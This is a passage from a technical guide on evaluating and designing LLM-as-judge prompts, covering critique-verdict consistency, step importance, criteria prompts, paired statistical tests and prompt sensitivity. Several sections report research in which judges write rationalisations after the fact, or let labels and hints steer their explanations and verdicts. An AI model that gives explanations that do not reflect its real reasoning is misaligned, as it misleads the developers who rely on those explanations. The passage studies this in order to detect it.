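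The two judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, assessed medical and scientific answers. In seven of eight settings, the critique matched the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict first. A critique written after the verdict can't have produced it, so a high consistency score is poor evidence that the critique explains the decision. It may only show that the judge can write a critique to fit a verdict it has already given.

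Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, because a verdict that contradicts its critique can't have followed from it in any sensible way. A person should look at these cases. Zhang and colleagues found that putting all the criteria in one call made Qwen2.5 3B's verdicts much less consistent with its critiques, but had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-20B. In seven of eight settings, scores from 0 to 10 were less consistent with their critiques than yes-or-no verdicts were, perhaps because it is harder to justify a 6 over a 7 than a yes over a no.

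Giving the verdict first also led to the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, which seems to conflict with the advice to put checks before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can mislead itself with a bad critique. The verdict-first judges accepted more good answers and more bad ones, so part of the change was that they were less strict. The labels also came from a majority vote of three other models. Testing both orders is worthwhile for a small judge, but these results aren't a strong reason to change the order for a capable one.

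Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested explanations by changing how summaries were labelled, which should make no difference. Judges compared two summaries of the same document, one from an older extraction program and one from a language model. They saw the same two summaries without labels, with the true labels, with the labels swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge.

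The labels shifted both the rankings and the explanations. The researchers also measured whether the explanation moved towards the label when swapping the labels left the verdict the same. If it did, at least part of the explanation came from the label and not from the text.

Tapwal and colleagues compared two ways to make judges less sensitive to labels. In one, the judge reasoned through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the other, it first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and a fixed weighted sum produced the ranking. They report that the second method made judges markedly less sensitive to labels. They argue that criteria alone still let the judge find reasons for a preference it already has. Locking the notes doesn't remove that risk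 entirely, because a judge that can see the labels while writing the notes can choose quotations to suit them. Where possible, hiding irrelevant information from the judge is simpler.

### Which written steps mattered

Even if some of the written reasoning did affect the verdict, a reader may not be able to tell which part. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied this for models solving maths problems. They defined the importance of step $t$ as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the same final answer:

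$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\ldots,t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\ldots,t-1)$$

Each chance was estimated as the share of 50 continuations from that point that reached the model's original answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote at one step that it might have misread the problem, and at a later step that it might have misplaced point A. Although the two steps read much alike, the first did not change the chance of the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

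Du and colleagues counted a step as important if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the main test did. They then asked LLM judges to rate the importance of each step from the text. The best judge, Qwen3.6 27B, did better than chance, but its score was nine times lower than the estimated ceiling on one set of problems and six times lower on another. (The ceiling allows for noise in the importance estimates.)

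Models trained specifically for the task reached roughly half the ceiling on solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with a right one. This may be because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that made a solution succeed.

These results are consistent with the 80.7% agreement on locating steps. A step can be essential to the logic but unimportant in this sense, because the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. A judge can therefore be good at finding a false step but bad at telling which step changed the outcome. The solutions in the main test came from a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, so the exact figures may not apply to a strong judge's reasoning.

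In another of their experiments, which is closer to judging, the same small model, with its built-in reasoning on, judged whether the writer was in the wrong in 100 accounts of personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, only 15% did, and the model's verdict matched the hint 95% of the time. It still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases no single step made much difference. A judge prompt that reveals which answer the developer expects could have the same effect.

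### Criteria as a diagnostic tool

Separate checks can be useful even if they don't explain the verdict, because a developer can test each one against trusted labels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a software framework for this in *Autorubric*. They tried it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations labelled for six criteria, including factual accuracy, helpfulness and response length. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion in a separate call.

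The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the labels, and the judge was right about response length 81% of the time. But it identified 70% of the responses that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long, so a developer who used the overall score to train a chatbot could end up with one that rambles.

The figure comes from few cases. The judge made 19 errors on length in 100 conversations, so there can't have been more than 22 responses that were too long. The figure is still enough to show that the check needs work. The developer could define "too long" more clearly, add examples or, where a word limit is good enough, have a program count the words.

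Comparing judges criterion by criterion can also reveal unclear criteria. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash assessed reports from three AI research systems against 931 criteria. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but they disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. A developer would therefore know to rewrite the critical analysis criteria first.

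A wrong reply to a check is wrong whether or not it influenced the verdict, so finding wrong replies doesn't require knowing why the judge gave its verdict. It does require labels for each criterion, because the judge's own explanations won't reveal a fault that it systematically misses. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every reply, but they describe such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that can't replace human review.

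### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can test whether a check affects the verdict by changing only the part of the answer that the check examines. In the $80 answer, this means replacing the faulty last step with one that calculates 20% of $100. The judge's reply on that step should then change from no to yes and its verdict to correct, while its other replies should stay the same.

| Reply to the check | Verdict | Likely explanation |
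|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The check may have influenced the verdict |
| Changes | Stays the same | The verdict doesn't depend on the check, or another fault is enough to reject the answer |
| Stays the same | Changes | Something other than the written check influenced the verdict |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The judge missed the change |

The second row needs care when an answer has several faults. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has too much in assets and already owns a home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A model's explanation correctly mentioned the assets but not the home, so the family would have been refused again after reducing its assets. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% were cases where the applicant could not have changed the decision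 by acting on what the explanation cited.

Similarly, if a rejected answer has two fatal faults, fixing one should change its check but not the verdict, even if the judge relies on both checks. It is therefore easier to add a single fault to a good answer, because under an all-must-pass rule that fault alone should change the verdict.

Some replies and verdicts will change by chance, as Rao and Callison-Burch saw when they repeated identical requests. The developer should therefore also run the unedited answers twice, and count only changes beyond the level seen between those two runs as an effect of the edit. A harmless edit of similar length is another useful control, since it shows whether the judge reacts to any change in the text.

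If the judge's written reply to a check and its verdict both change, the same overall impression could still have caused both. A stricter test keeps the answer fixed and changes the written reply before the judge gives its verdict. Wei and colleagues' test with altered checklist replies used the same idea. If the verdict follows the altered reply, the judge is using it. Otherwise, the verdict may not depend on the checks, or the judge may have detected that the altered reply is wrong, so the result is easier to interpret for borderline cases.

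Alternatively, a fixed rule can calculate the verdict from the judge's replies to the checks. The checks then explain the verdict by construction, and anyone can see which reply would have to change for the answer to pass. But the replies may still be wrong or show a halo effect, and the rule may combine them badly. A calculated verdict also misses any fault that no check covers.

It can help to ask the judge for a free-form verdict in a separate call and compare it with the verdict calculated from the checks. The calculated verdict remains official, and a person reads the cases where the two differ. If the judge keeps rejecting answers in its free-form verdicts that pass every check, the list is probably missing a criterion.

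## Testing a criteria prompt against free-form judgement

Published results can suggest which prompt to try first, but the effect of a criteria prompt has varied too much between judges and tasks for them to settle the choice. A developer can settle it with a few hundred labelled answers:

1. Write down what makes an answer right. Have people label the answers by that definition without seeing any judge's verdict.
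2. Split the answers into a development set and a held-out set, keeping all answers to the same question together.
3. Write two or three wordings of each prompt and improve them using only the development set.
4. Stop editing, then run every wording on the held-out set with the same model, settings and inputs.
5. Run every wording at least twice.
6. Record every verdict, every reply without a usable verdict, and the tokens for input, visible output and hidden reasoning.

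*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) ranks labels created independently by experts as the strongest form of validation, ahead of expert review of the judge's output. A vote among judges can't replace these labels because it hides the mistakes the judges share.

The held-out set guards against criteria that only fit the examples the developer has read. Someone who studies the judge's errors on 100 answers and writes a rule for each will see better results on those 100, even if the rules are useless elsewhere. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) observes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data for tuning a judge from the data for validating it.

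### Several wordings and repeated runs

Two wordings of the same request can give different verdicts, so one version of each prompt isn't enough. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges with a design that a developer can copy. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one wording and twice under another that asked for the same thing. The effect of rewording is then

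$$\Delta = (\text{agreement between wordings}) - (\text{agreement between identical runs})$$

so the judge's ordinary noise doesn't count as sensitivity to wording. The table shows the average drop in agreement, leaving out cases where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Drop in agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
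| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 7.4 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

The most consistent judge gave different verdicts under the two wordings on 2% of the factual statements, and the least consistent did so on about 20%. A criteria prompt that changes 10% of a judge's verdicts may therefore have no more effect than a paraphrase.

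A noisy judge can seem insensitive to wording because its ratings already vary when the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash's coherence ratings agreed only 67% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, and 62% of the time when it was reworded. The software used to run the model can also affect consistency, so the test should use the same software as the finished judge. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software for running a model as an agent) instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

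In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older models compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so most tasks should need fewer runs. Running the judge twice on a few hundred answers is enough to estimate its overall noise, but it doesn't double the sample size, because a judge tends to repeat its errors.

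The fairest comparison is between the average accuracies of the criteria wordings and the free-form wordings. If the criteria wordings range from 84% to 90% and the free-form wordings from 83% to 88%, finding a good wording matters more than choosing between the two kinds of prompt.

### Finding out which part helped

If the criteria prompt does better, the developer can add its parts one at a time to see which are worth keeping.

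| Prompt | What it contains | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | The task and the permitted verdicts | The starting point |
| Length control | The free-form prompt plus neutral text as long as the criteria | Against free-form: the effect of length |
| Criteria | The free-form prompt plus the criteria | Against the length control: the effect of the criteria |
| Ordered criteria | The same criteria plus an order of checks | Against criteria: the effect of the order |
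| Written checks | The same prompt plus a line on each check before the verdict | Against ordered criteria: the effect of the output format |

The neutral text could describe where the questions came from. It shouldn't mention care, accuracy or strictness, since any of these might change the verdicts. Testing the free-form prompt with a request for written reasoning is also worthwhile, because reasoning alone might produce a gain that would otherwise be credited to the criteria.

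The order of questions can matter even when their wording stays the same. In a test by Arunkumar V, a judge rated the quality of explanations of refused requests. It rated a useful explanation above a useless one 94% of the time when it first considered whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, and 89% of the time when it rated quality in a separate call.

When comparing prompts, it is easy to change two things at once by accident. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) includes a test of an output format in which the judge gave its evidence and rationale before the verdict, but the new prompt also told the judge to reason before choosing a label. The verdict stayed the same in 275 of 299 conversations. With only one run of each prompt, we can't tell how many of the other 24 changed because of the format, the instruction or chance.

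In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) added requirements to the prompt one at a time. Five models judged whether programs met their specifications, using over 700 tasks that each had a correct and a faulty version. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another added an explanation, and the longest also asked for a correction if the program failed. The models rejected more correct programs when the prompts asked for more. In the longest prompt the verdict came first, so the written explanation can't have caused the extra rejections. Asking for faults and fixes may have been enough to make the models expect faults.

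### A worked comparison

In an invented example, free-form judgement grades 340 of 400 held-out answers correctly and the criteria prompt grades 352 correctly.

| | Criteria prompt right | Criteria prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form right | 324 | 16 |
| Free-form wrong | 28 | 32 |

The 356 answers on which both prompts are right or both are wrong don't favour either one. That leaves 44 answers, split 28 to 16. If the prompts were equally accurate, each of those answers would be as likely to favour one prompt as the other. An exact two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

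$$p = 2\sum_{k=28}^{44}\binom{44}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{44} \approx 0.096$$

Chance alone would produce such a split about one time in ten, so the test doesn't establish the 3-point gain. Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious version, the McNemar mid-p test, which gives a p-value of 0.072. For the size of the gain, he recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which here runs from −0.3 to +6.3 points. He warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, because in his simulations they were too narrow for paired right-or-wrong data even with 100 items.

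The 0.05 threshold shouldn't decide the matter by itself. If one of the 44 answers had gone the other way, the split would have been 29 to 15 and the exact test would have given a p-value of 0.049. Running the same prompt again could easily change one verdict.

The result also doesn't show that the prompts are equally accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch treat two judges as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. Here that interval runs from 0.2 to 5.7 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. If the true rates matched the observed rates, the developer would need about 960 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

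The errors may still show a clear difference in strictness. Suppose 240 of the answers are right and 160 are wrong.

| | Free-form errors | Criteria prompt errors | Only criteria prompt right | Only free-form right | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (false acceptances) | 44 | 22 | 25 | 3 | p = 0.00003 |
| Right answers (false rejections) | 16 | 26 | 3 | 13 | p = 0.02 |

With the criteria prompt, the judge accepts half as many wrong answers but rejects more right ones. Both changes are much better established than the overall gain. At these rates, the criteria prompt leads to fewer errors than free-form judgement only if more than about 23% of the answers are wrong. In a batch with 10% wrong answers, its accuracy would be 88.9%, compared with 91.3% for free-form judgement. The developer should therefore work out the expected errors for the mix of answers the judge will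 grade.

If the criteria prompt adds 300 input tokens and 250 output tokens per answer, it costs an extra $4.50 per 1,000 answers at the GPT-5.4 prices quoted earlier. It also rejects 80 more answers per 1,000, and if a person rechecks every rejection, that work will probably cost much more than the extra tokens.

A developer who only wants to know what share of a model's answers are right can correct the judge's total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a labelled calibration set. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers and rejects a share $r$ of wrong ones, and it accepts a share $A$ of a new batch, the estimated share of right answers is

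$$\hat\theta = \frac{A + r - 1}{a + r - 1}$$

The criteria prompt has $a = 0.892$ and $r = 0.863$, so if it accepts 70% of a new batch, about 75% of the answers are probably right. This estimate assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and it can't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, comparing systems by uncorrected judge scores was most likely to show a false difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. If the sample is large, a small bias in favour of one system is enough to produce a false significant result.

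### Which verdicts change with the prompt

A judge can be equally accurate with two prompts but get different answers right. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, released in October, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested three sets of criteria on two benchmarks of answer pairs. Under the standard version, the judge had to choose the better or correct answer. Under the strict version, an answer with any material error should lose. Under the evidence-first version, the judge had to check facts and compliance internally before choosing. Five judges compared 619 pairs under each version, in both answer orders, and replied with a single letter.

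The one-letter reply keeps the output format fixed but leaves the judge no room to write out its checks. The evidence-first version therefore tests a change of wording more than a real sequence of checks. The strict version doesn't specify which answer should win if both contain a material error.

Ba and colleagues don't report accuracy for each set of criteria, so their results can't show which set is best. They aimed to predict which panel verdicts were wrong without using labels. They combined three warning signs: an uncertain panel, judges that disagreed with the rest, and sensitivity to the criteria or answer order. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that tests instruction following, the majority verdict was wrong for 37.1% of all test pairs but only 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On the other benchmark, the figures were 21.0% and 16.0%, though each of its test sets had only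 40 pairs.

The sensitivity score comes from a fitted model, not a direct count of how often an item's verdict changed. The model estimates how far each change in criteria or order shifts a judge's preference on the log-odds scale, and it applies the same shift to every item. A shift of 0.5 moves a 50% preference to 62%, but a 95% preference only to 97%. The score is therefore highest for close calls, and it can't be used to tell whether strict criteria affect one kind of answer in particular. A developer can check for that by reading the answers whose verdicts changed.

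Unanimous verdicts can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. In one Chatbot Arena example, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected, yet the item ranked among the most sensitive of all when only the order changed. Swapping the order is therefore an easy and useful check even when the judges agree.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) tested smaller prompt changes. Judges marked 653 constraints on 141 responses as met, partly met or not met. The prompt variants reordered the constraints, changed their formatting, or moved the sections of the prompt, none of which should affect a verdict. The table shows results for four of the judges, as percentages of constraint verdicts.

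| Judge | Accuracy with the original prompt | Verdict changed | Right became wrong | Wrong became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 77.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 10.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

For most judges, the changes for better and worse nearly cancelled out, so accuracy alone would not have shown them. Some of the changes could be noise, even though the judges used their most deterministic setting, because there were no repeated runs of the original prompt at that setting. Llama often failed to return a usable reply to the altered prompts. Counting those failures as changes raises its figure from 10.5% to 27.6%.

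People marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always said "met" would score 85.0% accuracy. Only three of the 11 judge configurations beat that. The judges were worst at recognising partly met constraints, which they usually marked as met. A developer with similarly lopsided labels should report accuracy for each label separately and add more failures to the test set.

### Repeating the test when the model changes

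A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang kept the main prompt fixed and compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
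| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest Qwen3 judge was much better than the smallest on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM or Judge's Verdict. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases were significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the 1.7B and 4B models. No MiniMax update made a significant difference. Even the latest release, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

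Because the audit used one main prompt, it doesn't show whether the advantage of a criteria prompt carries over to a new model. It may not, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt affected some models much more than others. After a model change, the developer should run both prompts again, including the free-form one that did worse last time. The developer can reuse the held-out answers if nobody has used them to revise the prompts, but otherwise needs new ones.

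The audit also shows why unusable replies need to be recorded separately. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, the final verdicts were up to 31.7 points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But their program had counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

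### From symptoms to remedies

Reading a few dozen errors of each kind usually suggests what to change. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that an LLM judge of Korean legal answers made two opposite errors. It rejected answers that were more specific than a concise reference, and it accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the responsible ministry. Telling the judge to be stricter in general would have made the first error worse. To fix both, the prompt needs to state more clearly what an answer must contain and what it may add.

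Small judges may need different fixes for different subjects. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges were false acceptances, but on competition maths they sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) includes a simple control for judges that compare answers, in which the judge sees two identical or two blank answers and may declare a tie. If the judge still picks a winner, something other than the answers' quality is influencing it.

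The table lists likely causes to check first. The developer should try one remedy at a time on the development set, then confirm the final prompt on held-out answers.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too many right answers rejected | Many checks can each reject an answer, or the prompt presses the judge to find faults | Let only essential checks reject; state which differences are acceptable |
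| Too many wrong answers accepted | The judge checks only the final result, or passes on minor checks outweigh a fatal fault | Name the fatal errors and let any one of them reject the answer |
| Missed omissions | The judge checks only what the answer contains | List the required items from the reference and look for each one |
| Partly met criteria marked as met | The boundary between partly and fully met is unclear | Define it with an example, or split the criterion into separate questions |
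| All criteria scored alike | A halo effect, overlapping criteria, or answers that really are uniformly good | Test answers with one planted fault; merge overlapping criteria; try separate calls |
| Verdict contradicts the written checks | The judge chooses the verdict freely after the checks | Calculate the verdict from the checks with a fixed rule |
| Verdicts change between identical runs | Borderline answers or a vague criterion | Clarify the boundary; combine several runs or send these cases to a person |
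| A winner chosen between identical answers | Position bias, or no option to declare a tie | Allow ties; judge both orders and accept only consistent choices |
| Many unusable replies | A complicated output format or a low token limit | Simplify the format or raise the limit; never replace a missing verdict with a default |
| Gains only on the development set | The criteria fit particular examples | Remove narrow rules and test on new answers |
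| Higher cost, same errors | The judge writes checks that nobody reads and that don't improve its verdicts | Ask for the verdict alone and test again |
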